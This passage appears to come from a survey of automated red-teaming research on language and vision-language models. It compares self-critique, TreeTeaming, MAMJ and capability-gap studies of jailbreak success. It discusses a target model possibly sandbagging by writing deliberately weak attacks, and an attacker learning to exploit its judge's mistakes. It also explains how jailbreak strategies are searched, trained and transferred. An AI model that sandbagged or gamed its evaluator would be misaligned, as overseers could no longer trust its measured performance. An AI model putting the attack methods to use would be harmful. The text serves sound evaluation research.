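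| Target | Attack | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, Claude Code | Direct | 42% | 25% |
| | Indirect | 31% | 17% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenAI Agents SDK | Direct | 71% | 65% |
| | Indirect | 82% | 67% |

The drop was between 6 and 17 points, which is at least as large as self-criticism's overall advantage of 5.9 points, so reasoning might account for all of that advantage. The ablation can't confirm this because it has no external critic for comparison. Its figures also differ from the main results, presumably because the tasks were different. With its reasoning intact, GPT-5.1 in the OpenAI framework scored 71 percent on direct attacks and 82 percent on indirect ones in the ablation, compared with 85.5 and 66.1 percent in the first table.

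If the target critiques itself well because it has more information, an outside critic given the full record, including the reasoning, should do about as well. The external critic in the experiment worked from some version of the record, but Kang and colleagues don't specify what that version contained. It may have done worse because it lacked information, not because it was a separate session. A developer could fix that by saving better logs.

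Access also limits who can use the method. Somebody who hides an instruction on a website can't ask a visitor's agent why it ignored the instruction. The attacker could test the attack on another copy of the agent, but many commercial systems hide the model's full reasoning. Developers testing their own models have fewer of these problems and probably have the most to gain.

### Why the target writes weaker attacks

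The self-proposal arrangement has the same critic as the best arrangement, so Kang and colleagues put the 17-point loss down to the writing stage.

Open refusal is part of the reason. Under self-proposal, the share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9 to 47.8 percent, and the share of individual steps with one rose from 10.1 to 33 percent. GPT-5.1 in OpenClaw went from almost never refusing to refusing on 84 percent of tasks. It still succeeded on 56.7 percent of direct attacks and 42.7 percent of indirect ones, so on many tasks it must have refused at one point and succeeded at another.

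Other setups don't fit this explanation. Gemini refused on 71 to 80 percent of tasks in all three arrangements, yet self-proposal lowered its attack success rate (ASR) only a little. GPT-5.1 in the OpenAI framework refused on only 3.6 percent of tasks under self-proposal, but its ASR fell by 24.9 points on direct attacks and 22 on indirect ones.

Kang and colleagues describe that unexplained loss as consistent with sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The model might return something that looks like an attack but leaves out the change its own diagnosis called for. They note that a motive can't be inferred from weak attacks. A general lack of skill can't explain the loss, because the external proposer was the same model and wrote better attacks from the same kind of diagnosis.

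The target may not have underperformed deliberately. Its session may not have included the history of earlier attempts that the external proposer had, so it may have repeated ideas that had already failed. The session was also full of instructions and tool output from another job, such as handling a customer's account, which may be a poor setting for writing an attack. Safety training may also make a model's wording milder by default.

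Models can also attack badly because they are confused. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) had four models attack nine others in conversation. One attacker, Qwen3 235B, often revealed its tactics to the target despite instructions to keep them secret. It sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Its results alone might have suggested that it was underperforming on purpose.

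A repeat of the experiment could distinguish these explanations if it used a harmless goal, such as getting an agent to write "purple", and gave both proposers the same history. If the target's session still produced worse attacks, its safety training would be an unlikely cause. If the gap appeared only with harmful goals, safety training would be involved, but showing that the model underperformed on purpose would require further evidence, such as written reasoning in which it plans a weak attack.

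Reasoning may even help with criticism but hinder attack writing. Kang and colleagues found that it made criticism more useful, while *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports turning reasoning off in its attacker, GLM-4.7-Flash, because the model refused to write attacks when reasoning was on.

### Missing budgets, task counts and error bars

Kang and colleagues say that a final version of their paper should add details including the number of attempts allowed, the number of tasks in each comparison, how they detected refusals, and whether the results come from one run or several. Chen and colleagues allowed up to ten rounds when they built the benchmark's attacks, but Kang and colleagues may have used a different limit.

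Whether the 5.9-point gain could be due to chance depends on the number of tasks. If each arrangement had its own tasks, a gap of that size would need about 530 runs per arrangement to be statistically significant at the usual 95 percent level, while the 17-point loss would need only about 65. The category results suggest there were enough runs. In telecom, for example, ASRs of 57.1 and 95.2 percent fit 12 and 20 successes out of 21 tasks. Adding up the task counts inferred this way gives roughly 300 telecom tasks, which GPT-5.1 attempted in two frameworks. The overall gain is therefore probably not just luck.

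Some of the most striking results are probably based on very few runs. The largest effects in any domain were for direct attacks in office workflow, where self-criticism raised the ASR by 22.3 points, from 44.4 to 66.7 percent, and self-proposal brought it down by 44.5 points, to 22.2 percent. These rates match 4/9, 6/9 and 2/9. If there were only nine runs per condition, the gain from self-criticism is just two more successes. The category table for workflow can't be used to check this, because its numbers are identical to those in the telecom table, apparently by mistake.

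The totals are also hard to reconcile with the results for each setup. On direct attacks, self-criticism added 1.0, 9.8 and 5.7 points in the three main setups but only 2.9 overall. To average 2.9, Gemini would need most of the weight. But Gemini's ASRs are about 43 percent and the overall ones are 73.1 and 76 percent, so no weighting of the three setups can produce both the overall gain and the overall ASRs. Perhaps the arrangements covered somewhat different tasks. A plain average of the six main rows in the table gives a gain of 8 points for self-criticism and a loss of 17 for self-proposal, so both findings hold, though the first is somewhat larger than reported.

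### What to test before applying this to images

These results are about agents that use tools, and they may not apply to a VLM that answers questions about pictures. In *IDEATOR*, the attacker already has almost everything in the target's context, so self-criticism may add nothing unless the target reasons in writing. For an agent that works from screenshots, the session contains far more, and the advantage could be as large as it was for Kang and colleagues.

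*SIR* tested computer-use agents, but it compared attacks with and without feedback from failures, not critics inside and outside the failed session.

A convincing test with images would repeat the three arrangements on a VLM, with the same model in every role, the same image generator and the same number of queries. It would also need some conditions that text agents don't:

- Several external critics, one with only the response, one with the picture too, and one with the full record and reasoning. This would show whether the session matters or only the information in it.
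- Human labels for the cause of each failure, because a self-critic may repeat the target's misreading of the picture.
- More than one drawing of each proposed picture, so that a badly drawn flower doesn't count against a good proposal.
- Separate refusal counts for the proposer and the image generator. A model that won't write an attack in words might still describe a picture, or the generator might refuse to draw it.

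### Willing attackers and capable attackers

A model that writes attacks must be both capable and willing, but safety training tends to make models less willing as they become more capable. *IDEATOR* lists this trade-off between weak alignment and strong capabilities as a limitation of its method. The researchers used the permissive MiniGPT-4 as the attacker in their main test. They wanted a stronger attacker for the harder part of their benchmark, so they used Gemini with its adjustable safety settings turned off.

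As a rough model, the chance that an attacker succeeds in a given round is *w* × *s*, where *w* is the chance that it writes a real attack and *s* is the chance that a real attack from it works. A skilled model with *s* = 60 percent that cooperates only 20 percent of the time succeeds in 12 percent of rounds, while a less skilled one with *s* = 20 percent that cooperates 95 percent of the time succeeds in 19 percent. The less skilled attacker gets better results, but neither figure measures how the target would fare against an attacker that was both skilled and willing.

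An attacker model that refuses to write attacks can make the target look safer than it is. If the tester reports only the attack success rate, each refusal counts as a round the target survived. The problem is worst in self-attack, because safety training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests may also teach it to refuse to write attacks. The same training then lowers the success rate in both roles, even if an outside attacker could easily break the model.

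Kang and colleagues' results show that the choice of proposer can distort a safety comparison enough to reverse the ranking. With self-proposal in OpenClaw, direct attacks succeeded 56.7 percent of the time on GPT-5.1 and 62.3 percent on GPT-5.5, so the newer model looked slightly less safe. With an external proposer, the rates were 86.2 and 64.7 percent, and the newer model looked much safer. The two models faced different selections of tasks, so the comparison isn't clean.

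An attacker can also distort results without refusing. In the experiment by Hagendorff and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 obtained the most harmful grade of answer for 90 percent of 70 requests, while Qwen3 235B did so for 12.9 percent against the same nine targets. A tester who had only Qwen3 would have concluded that those targets were fairly robust.

Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026) report in *ATTCK-R* that most aligned models refuse to act as the attacker, so researchers depend on whichever compliant model is available. They propose shared testing facilities with restricted access. OpenAI has avoided the problem internally by using a model it never trained to refuse, but outside researchers rarely have one.

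Researchers can still report how often the attacker refused and how often it wrote something that wasn't an attack. They can also use the same attacker for every target they want to rank, as *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* did for its main set of five targets. Results from a weak attacker would still understate how vulnerable the targets are, but a target's score would no longer depend on how readily it writes attacks.

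## What is gained when the attacker learns from many attacks?

Unlike *IDEATOR*, two systems from 2026 apply what they learn on one goal to the next. TreeTeaming, from March, builds a collection of written attack strategies. MAMJ (Meta-Adaptive Multimodal Jailbreaking), from August, improves one written strategy and then trains the attacker. Both report high attack success rates (ASRs), but both make many queries that the usual per-goal query budget does not count.

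### What the attacker keeps

If an attacker works through a hundred photographs of purple things, trying to get the VLM to write the word "purple", three things could improve along the way.

| What improves | Example | What remains after the goal |
|---|---|---|
| A single attack | A close-up of one lavender flower with a narrow question | That picture and that question |
| A strategy | The written advice "leave no room for a description" | Advice that any attacker can read and apply to the next photograph |
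| The attacker's weights | A model that now writes narrow questions without any advice | A changed model |

The finished lavender attack won't work on a photograph of a plum. A written strategy can be reused on other images, but only by a model able to follow it. A developer can also read the strategy and see roughly what to fix. An attacker whose weights have been trained doesn't need a written strategy, but nobody can read the weights, so it has to produce attacks before anyone can tell what it has learned.

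PAIR improves only single attacks, and Perez and colleagues improved only the weights of their red model. TreeTeaming improves attacks and strategies, and MAMJ improves attacks, strategies and weights.

### Strategy libraries before TreeTeaming

The idea of a reusable library comes from text-only research. In *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), a model compared pairs of earlier attacks in which one scored higher than the other, and described what had changed. The system stored each description in the library under the response to the weaker attack. When a target later gave a similar response, the attacker looked up what had helped before.

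The method's attack success rate averaged 57.7 percent across eight models, compared with 33.1 percent for the best rival. Building the library could take 300,000 queries, because it involved five passes through the same 400 requests used in the final test, with up to 150 attempts per request in each pass. Liu, Li and colleagues gave the rival methods the same total number of attempts. When they tried the library on new requests, the success rate fell by less than four points, so the results were not simply due to memorising the test.

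A later comparison was less favorable to AutoDAN-Turbo. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 attacks on five language models, with at most 100 queries per request and the same small attacker model for every method that needed one. AutoDAN-Turbo had an average attack success rate of 61.7 percent, compared with 60.8 percent for PAIR, which starts from scratch on each goal. The random variations of Hughes and colleagues averaged 81.3 percent without an attacker model.

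The averages don't show how much the results varied by target model. AutoDAN-Turbo beat PAIR by 12.5 and 15 points on two Llama models, but lost by six points on GPT-4o and by 14.5 on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. He and colleagues suggest that the gpt-oss models refuse in such uniform language that their replies provide little information for choosing a strategy from the library. An attacker that looks up strategies by the target's reply can't tell one failure from another if every failure gets the same reply.

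A library's effectiveness also depends on the model that uses it. Liu, Li and colleagues gave seven attackers 21 strategies learned with Llama 2 7B. Against Llama 3 8B, the unchanged library had a success rate of 39.2 percent when Llama 2 7B used it and 57 percent when Llama 3 70B did.

### How TreeTeaming decides what to try

TreeTeaming arranges its strategies in a tree, with broad categories as the main branches and specific strategies under each. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, directs the search. A second component turns a strategy into a picture and text for a particular question, with up to five attempts to get it right.

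When an attack fails, a model classifies the target's response, and the next attempt at that question takes the reason into account. After all the attempts for a strategy, the model looks for the most common reason for failure and passes it to the director. In the lavender example, a single pink flower calls for a new picture, but the strategy needs to change if, for 40 of 50 photographs, the target describes colours instead of naming them.

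At each step the director either refines an existing strategy or invents a new one. It starts from the strategy with the highest ASR and works down, looking for one that exceeds a threshold and has had fewer than two refinements. If none qualifies, it adds a new strategy. With *N* strategies tried so far, a limit of 15, a starting value of 0.4 and a floor of 0.1, the threshold is:

*τ* = max{0.4 × (1 − *N*/15), 0.1}

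The success rate a strategy needs to qualify is 0.4 × 10/15 = 0.267 after five strategies and 0.4 × 5/15 = 0.133 after ten. From the twelfth onwards, the floor of 0.1 applies. Li and colleagues test each strategy on 50 questions during the search, so a strategy needs 14 successes after five strategies and seven after ten.

Suppose the best three of the first five strategies succeed on 34, 22 and 8 percent of questions. The director refines the first. If that strategy uses up its two refinements, the second is still below the 26.7 percent threshold, so the director tries a new strategy. The threshold falls as strategies accumulate, and once there are ten, 22 percent is enough for the director to return to the second strategy and refine it.

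The starting threshold of 0.4 never applies, because TreeTeaming creates three to six strategies before its first decision, which lowers the threshold to between 0.32 and 0.24. The starting value doesn't seem to matter much. Doubling it to 0.8 lowered the ASR on Gemma 3 from 92 to 89.6 percent.

### One good attack against fifteen strategies

Li and colleagues tested 12 vision-language models on 500 questions and reported an average attack success rate of 89.5 percent. TreeTeaming had the highest rate on every model except GPT-4o, where MML did better. MML is the fixed attack whose pictures were too hard for LLaVA to decipher.

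| Target | MML | TreeTeaming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.8% | 87.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.8% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.6% | 76.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.4% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.6% | 98.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% |

TreeTeaming's 100 percent success rate on LLaVA confirms that the model was easy to attack by other means. Unlike a fixed attack, TreeTeaming could drop a strategy that LLaVA couldn't follow and find a simpler one.

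Searching has little advantage on targets that can read MML's pictures. Over the first four models in the table, MML averages 77.7 percent and TreeTeaming 79.4. Most of TreeTeaming's lead in the overall average comes from models on which MML failed because they could not read its pictures. A developer testing a single capable model would want to run both, since a search that ends at 87.6 percent can miss weaknesses that a known attack already exposes.

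TreeTeaming could also make many more attempts than the fixed attacks. Fixed attacks got five runs per question, while TreeTeaming could use 15 strategies with five attempts each, or 75 attempts per question, not counting the extra tests after each refinement. Li and colleagues don't say how they combine the strategies into one success rate, but the rate rises as they add strategies, as it would if one working strategy were enough. They describe their five attempts as an order of magnitude fewer than the 50 rounds of Trust-VLM, an earlier system that reached 82 percent on GPT-4o. That comparison holds only for a single strategy, since all 15 together can take 75 attempts.

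More attempts also gave the judge, Llama Guard 3, more chances to count a failed attack as a success. Its verdicts matched the majority vote of three people on 91 percent of 200 responses. A second judge gave similar success rates for TreeTeaming, 89.8 percent on GPT-4o and 61.4 percent on Claude, but Li and colleagues didn't use it to re-score the rival methods.

The search used 50 questions at a time from the test set, which could also have inflated the results, but this matters less. Even if it used the same 50 throughout and TreeTeaming succeeded on all of them, its ASR against GPT-4o on the other 450 would still be 86.2 percent.

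### Does the tree itself help?

A fairer test keeps the same limits on strategies and attempts and removes only the tree, so the director gets a list of strategies without categories.

| Target | Tree | Flat list |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 96.4% | 94.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.0% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.6% | 71.8% |

The gap on GPT-4o is 79 questions out of 500, far too large to be explained by chance in which questions were chosen. But a search's results can also depend on luck in its early strategies, and the results appear to come from only one search per condition. According to Li and colleagues, new strategies in a flat list tend to be small variations on old ones, while categories push the director to try different kinds.

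Using a better model to carry out the attacks also helps. Replacing Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-Max as director raised the ASR on Qwen3-VL-235B by 4.2 points, and replacing the model that builds the attacks with Qwen3-Max raised it by 8.8 points. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither change raised it by a full point.

The clearest evidence that the search produces reusable knowledge comes from two older fixed attacks. Li and colleagues picked out one general idea from the finished search trees and added it to both. This raised their attack success rates on GPT-4o from 3.4 to 87.5 percent and from 4.9 to 86 percent. The modified attacks involved no search, so a larger search budget can't explain the increase. However, the learning was partly human because people chose the idea.

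### How different are the strategies?

Li and colleagues measure the diversity of their attacks in several ways. They convert each picture into a vector with CLIP, average the similarity between pairs, and subtract the result from 1. TreeTeaming scores 0.641 on this measure and Trust-VLM scores 0.5. For texts, they subtract the average overlap in wording from 1, and TreeTeaming scores 0.83, slightly below Trust-VLM's 0.88.

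TreeTeaming also compares the strategies themselves, by turning each strategy's written description into a vector and measuring how far apart the vectors lie and how evenly they spread. The baseline is a set of 15 published attacks. With 15 strategies, TreeTeaming's distance score is up to 7.2 percent higher than the baseline's. The evenness score, called kNN-entropy, is 2.705 for the strategies found on GPT-4o and 2.694 for the published set.

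That last difference is very small. The baseline's scores for 5, 10 and 15 strategies are also close to the natural logarithms of those numbers, which suggests the measure mostly reflects the number of strategies. Still, matching the variety of 15 attacks that separate research groups invented is a respectable result for a system that started from a single example.

These measures cover only the descriptions, not the pictures, a limitation that Li and colleagues acknowledge. They also don't show how many separate weaknesses the target has, since strategies with different descriptions may exploit the same one. For example, "ask a narrower question" and "offer two possible answers" might both work because the VLM learned to avoid "purple" only in open-ended replies. A developer could test whether strategies share a weakness by training the target to resist one and checking which of the others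 still work.

### Reusing strategies on another model

TreeTeaming's strategies transferred to GPT-4o much better than its finished attacks did.

| Developed against | Finished attacks on GPT-4o | Strategies on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL | 18.8% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 29.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.6% | 87.6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that strategies transfer to another model even when particular attacks don't. That is plausible, but the comparison favours strategies. The finished attacks went to GPT-4o unchanged, while the system used each borrowed strategy to produce new attacks, which it could revise after seeing GPT-4o's responses. Some of the difference must come from this refinement. A control in which the system refined its attacks without borrowed strategies would show how much.

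Reuse does save time. A complete evaluation took 11.75 hours per model, and starting from a borrowed tree cut this to 6.82 hours.

### How MAMJ trains its attacker

MAMJ keeps one general strategy instead of a collection. Let *θ* be the text of the strategy, *φ* the attacker's weights, and *r* the judge's harmfulness score from 0 to 1. For each goal *q*, the attacker writes a picture description *d* and a text *t*. The quantity to maximise is the average score over goals and attacks:

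*f*(*θ*, *φ*) = E[*r*(*q*, *d*, *t*)]

(*θ*\*, *φ*\*) = arg max *f*(*θ*, *φ*)

The second line means that MAMJ looks for the strategy and weights that together give the highest average. It first keeps the weights fixed and improves the strategy through its cycle of written criticism and testing. It then keeps the strategy fixed and trains the weights by reinforcement learning, which makes the attacker more likely to write the kinds of attack that scored well. It doesn't then revise the strategy for the trained attacker, so a better combination of strategy and weights may exist.

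The second stage compares each attack only with other attacks on the same goal. Otherwise, a mediocre attack on an easy goal would receive more credit than a good attack on a hard one. Cui and colleagues found that comparing attacks across different goals lowered the final ASR by at least five points.

All the training was against GPT-4o. The test used 1,680 items from MM-SafetyBench, with two rounds per item for MAMJ and three for *IDEATOR*.

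| Target | *IDEATOR* | MAMJ, results table | MAMJ, abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.85% | 82.02% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.67% | 79.29% | 78.9% |
| Seed 2.0 | 62.92% | 83.04% | 82.3% |

The paper's abstract and results table disagree. For GPT-4o, the difference is about 17 items. Averaging the 13 subject categories equally doesn't explain it, since that gives 81.4 percent. The abstract also reports a lead of up to 24.1 points, but the largest lead in the table is 22.6. Perhaps the abstract describes an earlier run. The table also shows identical scores for one fixed attack on GPT-4o and Gemini in every category, which looks like a copying error. These problems don't undermine a lead of about 20 points, but the decimals aren't very reliable.

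### Which part of the training helped?

| Attacker tested on GPT-4o | ASR |
|---|---|
| Generic strategy, original weights | 35.4% |
| Improved strategy, original weights | 68.7% |
| Generic strategy, trained weights | 63.2% |
| Improved strategy, trained weights | 82.0% |

The improved strategy alone adds 33.3 points, and the trained weights alone add 27.8. Together they add 46.6, less than the sum of the separate gains, so the attacker seems to learn some of the same things in both stages.

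Cui and colleagues call the strategy the main source of the gain. That is true when the baseline is a generic strategy, but *IDEATOR*'s hand-written instructions already reach 61.85 percent with the same attacker model. Compared with that result, the improved strategy adds about seven points and the updated weights add another 13.

Learning from many failures at once worked better than learning from one at a time. When each revision responded to a single failure, the strategy reached 56.4 percent, below *IDEATOR*. Giving a model a batch of failures raised this to 62.8 percent, and having a critic analyse each failure first raised it to 68.7 percent. A single failure may be a fluke of the picture or the target, so a strategy revised after every failure can end up adapting to flukes.

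### Is it a stronger attacker?

Every method in the MAMJ comparison used the same attacker model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, and the same image generator, so a better starting model doesn't explain the lead.

This control does not account for help from a larger model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which diagnosed failures during training. *IDEATOR* had no such help. The improved strategy may therefore contain some of the larger model's knowledge. Training with the 32-billion-parameter model as its own critic would settle the question and bring MAMJ closer to a model that learns from itself.

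### Is it more queries?

MAMJ uses fewer queries at test time, but its training also takes queries. Cui and colleagues ran the search for a strategy seven times, because its results varied, and kept the best strategy. Each run made up to 156 attacks, or up to 1,092 across all seven. Reinforcement learning took another 7,680, for a training total of up to 8,772 queries.

| Queries to targets | *IDEATOR* | MAMJ |
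|---|---|---|
| Training | 0 | 8,772 |
| One test of 1,680 items | 5,040 | 3,360 |
| Total after one test | 5,040 | 12,132 |
| Total after seven tests | 35,280 | 32,292 |

For a single test on GPT-4o, MAMJ uses a total of 7.2 queries per item and *IDEATOR* uses three. Cui and colleagues never gave *IDEATOR* seven queries per item, so MAMJ's lead on GPT-4o could come partly from its larger total budget. In *IDEATOR*'s own experiment on MiniGPT-4, going from three separate attempts to seven raised the ASR by 21 points, about as much as MAMJ's whole lead. Extra attempts might help less on GPT-4o, which is a much harder target.

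The results on Gemini and Seed are better evidence of learning. MAMJ beat *IDEATOR* by 22.6 points on Gemini and 20.1 on Seed. Extra access to those models can't explain the lead, because MAMJ made no training queries to either and used a third fewer queries than *IDEATOR* during the test.

### Is it a favourable judge?

GPT-4o was the target during training and the judge in both training and the main test. An attacker rewarded thousands of times by the same judge could learn that judge's mistakes.

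In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia trained a text-only attacker against safeguards for financial chatbots. Manual checks in early tests showed that the rewards could overstate the number of real successes. In a set of cases that the researchers reviewed themselves, the judge, Opus 4.8, had marked attacks as breaking a particular policy when the reply had not broken it. They collected the set to study such errors, so it doesn't show how often false rewards occur.

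Cui and colleagues re-scored the responses from GPT-4o with Seed 2.0 as the judge. MAMJ's ASR fell from 82.02 to 81.13 percent and *IDEATOR*'s from 61.85 to 61.25 percent. If the attacker had mainly learned quirks of GPT-4o's judging, its score should have fallen much further. The check doesn't rule out mistakes that both judges share, since they used the same grading instructions and nobody compared either with human verdicts. Using one judge for every method doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either, because a judge's error rate can differ from one attack method to another, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out.

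Much of MAMJ's improvement over *IDEATOR* on GPT-4o is in getting answers that the benchmark forbids but that many people would consider fairly harmless. Government decisions, legal opinions and financial advice make up about a quarter of the test items but account for 173 of MAMJ's 339 extra successes. In these categories an attack can succeed by getting tailored legal or financial advice, which is a much milder failure than help with a crime. On illegal activity, MAMJ did slightly worse than *IDEATOR*, succeeding on 85 of 97 items compared with 87.

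### Does the learning carry over?

The training goals came from the same procedure and the same 13 categories as the test goals, although Cui and colleagues removed close duplicates. To check whether the attacker's skill carried over to another benchmark, they tested it on 500 goals from SafeBench without further training. Its attack success rate against GPT-4o was 87.8 percent, compared with 79 percent for *IDEATOR*.

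The lead is less than half as large as before, but *IDEATOR* also left fewer goals to win. MAMJ eliminated 42 percent of *IDEATOR*'s failures on SafeBench and 53 percent on MM-SafetyBench, so most of the benefit did carry over. (TreeTeaming's 87.6 percent on GPT-4o also comes from a benchmark called SafeBench, but it is a different one.)

Defences reduced the benefit much more. Cui and colleagues tested four: AdaShield and VLMGuard-R1, which add safety instructions for the target, and Llama Guard 4 and LlavaGuard, which filter its answers.

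| GPT-4o with | *IDEATOR* | MAMJ | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 61.9% | 82.0% | 20.2 points |
| AdaShield | 48.0% | 52.7% | 4.7 points |
| VLMGuard-R1 | 42.7% | 49.2% | 6.4 points |
| Llama Guard 4 | 41.1% | 54.2% | 13.0 points |
| LlavaGuard | 49.6% | 64.2% | 14.5 points |

MAMJ stays ahead under all four defences, but AdaShield, which only adds instructions, cuts its lead by about three quarters. What the attacker learned seems to depend partly on how GPT-4o behaves without defences. The attacker had no chance to train against the defences, and one that did may be more successful than these figures suggest.

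### When training pays for itself

He and colleagues argue for counting queries to the target, because companies limit them and may suspend accounts that send many attacks. They count calls to the attacker model separately. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a project that turns published attacks into runnable code, compares methods by tokens instead. It finds that PAIR has a high ASR but uses far more tokens per query than some attacks with competitive results.

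In attacks that use pictures, generating the pictures takes most of the computation. Cui and colleagues estimate that generating one picture takes as much computation as processing 700,000 tokens with a language model of similar size. Pictures account for about 97 percent of the computation used to train MAMJ. By this estimate, MAMJ uses less computation in total than *IDEATOR* after about 8,900 test items, or a little over five passes through MM-SafetyBench. Over the seven tests in the study, it used 8 percent less. The estimate leaves out the additional training runs used to compare settings.

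*TROJail* (2025) reports a similar tradeoff for a text-only attacker that works through conversation. Training took about 1,500 minutes on four graphics processors. The trained attacker then needed an average of 6.5 queries per attack, counting calls to every model, compared with 27 to 29 for two methods without training. For a company that tests every new release, the saved queries could quickly make up for the training time, but a researcher testing one model once would usually do better with an attacker that needs no training.

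## How does success change as models become more capable?

Cui and colleagues trained MAMJ's attacker against a fixed target, GPT-4o. When a model attacks itself, the target changes along with the attacker. A better version of the model may write cleverer attacks, but it may also be harder to fool. Self-attack therefore becomes more successful from one generation to the next only if skill at attacking grows faster than resistance.

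### More than 600 pairings

Panfilov and colleagues measured both effects on language models. Their study included more than 500 attacker-target pairs in its first version, from May 2025, and more than 600 in the February 2026 revision. The pairs cover 29 targets and four text attacks that imitate human red teamers, with up to 25 attempts at each request. The researchers had removed the attackers' safety training, so a low attack success rate (ASR) mostly reflects an unskilled attacker or a resistant target, rather than a refusal to write attacks.

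Panfilov and colleagues examine what happens when red teaming becomes a "weak-to-strong" problem, in which the models under test surpass the people or models testing them. They found that more capable models were better attackers, and that the attack success rate (ASR) fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of multiple-choice questions in subjects from physics to psychology. They then converted each score *p* to a logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

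logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

A score of 50 percent has a logit of 0. Converting scores to logits stretches the ends of the scale, where each extra point is harder to gain. Going from 50 to 60 percent adds 0.41 to the logit, while going from 80 to 90 percent, which halves the number of wrong answers, adds 0.81.

The capability gap is the attacker's logit minus the target's, so it is positive when the attacker is the more capable model. The median fit across targets is:

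logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

If the attacker and the target have the same score, the gap is 0 and logit(ASR) is −0.79, so the ASR is 1/(1 + *e*^0.79), or about 31 percent. The table shows other gaps, with the score an attacker would need for each against a target that scores 50 percent.

| Gap | Attacker's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 1% |
| −1 | 27% | 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 31% |
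| +1 | 73% | 72% |
| +2 | 88% | 94% |

An attacker must therefore score higher than its target to succeed on half the requests. The required gap is 0.79/1.73 = 0.46, so an attacker would have to score about 79 percent against a target that scores 70 percent.

These predictions are for a budget of 25 attempts, and the 7 percent predicted at a gap of −1 would presumably be higher with 1,000. The formula also becomes less reliable for models near the top of the benchmark, because an error of one percentage point in a score of 90 percent shifts the logit by about 0.12, three times as much as at 50 percent.

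The attack success rate correlated more strongly with attackers' scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro than with their scores in some other subjects. This may mean that knowledge of how people think and behave helps with persuasion. But models that do well in one subject usually do well in others, so knowledge of social science may not be what makes the attacks work.

### What the formula predicts for self-attack

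When a model attacks itself, the gap between attacker and target scores is always 0, so the formula predicts an attack success rate (ASR) of about 31 percent for every generation of model.

This prediction assumes that equal capability gains in the attacker and the target have exactly opposite effects, because the formula uses only the difference between the two logits. If one unit of capability instead added 1.73 to logit(ASR) when the attacker gained it but subtracted only 1.5 when the target did, each one-unit improvement in the model would raise logit(ASR) for self-attack by 0.23. One such step would take the ASR from 31 to 36 percent. If the target's gain subtracted 2 instead, the ASR would fall to 26 percent. A median over many different targets could hide a drift of this size in either direction.

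A gap of 0 also only approximates self-attack, because it covers any two models with equal scores, including models from different companies that share no weights or training data. Even when the attacker and target began as the same model, they differed because the attacker had lost its safety training. The attacker also used only text and worked from outside the target's session, without the private reasoning that seemed to help the self-critics of Kang and colleagues.

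*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) reports some results for models paired with themselves. The study used the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 as both attackers and targets. The attacks aimed to cause faithfulness errors, such as answers that depart from the supplied material, rather than to get forbidden content.

| Attacker | ASR on the 8B model | ASR on the 70B model |
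|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.47% | 1.67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.20% | 2.93% |

Using the larger model as the attacker multiplied the odds of success by about 1.7 against one target and 1.8 against the other. Using it as the target cut the odds by about a third with either attacker. When the larger model replaced the smaller one in both roles, the two effects nearly cancelled out, and the success rate rose from 2.47 to 2.93 percent. The published confidence intervals are consistent with 1,500 attempts per attacker-target pair, which would mean 37 successes rose to 44, a difference that could easily be chance.

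We would expect that pattern from the capability gap, but it comes from two models in one family. Other attackers in the same experiment did not follow it. The small Phi-3.5-mini was the best of the eight, and it did better against the stronger target, with 13 percent on the 70B model and 10.27 percent on the 8B model. Gemma 2 27B did about as well against the 8B model as that model did against itself. The researchers suggest that a model's design may matter more than its size.

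### What a better judge changes

A more capable model might also be a better judge of its own attacks. Panfilov and colleagues found that better judges helped in choosing among attacks but did not improve the best attack found in 25 tries.

Suppose an attacker writes 25 questions about the lavender photograph, and three of them get the target to write "purple". A good judge would pick one of those three as the final attack, while a poor judge might pick one that got "pink". An attacker that could submit only one question would therefore do much better with the good judge, but someone who checked all 25 would find three successes with either judge. If the good judge had also guided the search, the attacker would have found better questions along the way, but this effect didn't appear.

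This fits the earlier observation that a score measures how well an attack did but doesn't show what to change. A cheap judge may therefore be good enough for a developer to use inside the loop if a more reliable judge, or a person, reviews every attempt afterwards.

The result assumes that the search continues for all 25 attempts, so it doesn't cover loops that can end early because of a false alarm. It also doesn't apply to systems such as MAMJ, whose attacker can learn the judge's mistakes.

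### Targets and attackers that don't fit the curve

Some early Llama models were exceptions to the trend in the study by Panfilov and colleagues, resisting attacks better than expected from their modest benchmark scores. A likely reason is that Meta gave its early chat models strict safety training. Such training lowers the constant in the formula. If the constant fell from −0.79 to −2.79, the predicted ASR at a gap of 0 would drop from 31 to 6 percent with no change in either model's general ability.

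Panfilov and colleagues also warn that specially trained attackers may not follow the trend. An attacker can become much better at attacking without improving at the general knowledge and reasoning that MMLU-Pro measures. GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained to attack other models, is the best-known example, but small models can be trained too. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B to write attacks for new goals described in ordinary language. The researchers tested it on only three targets and say that others should repeat the work with more models.

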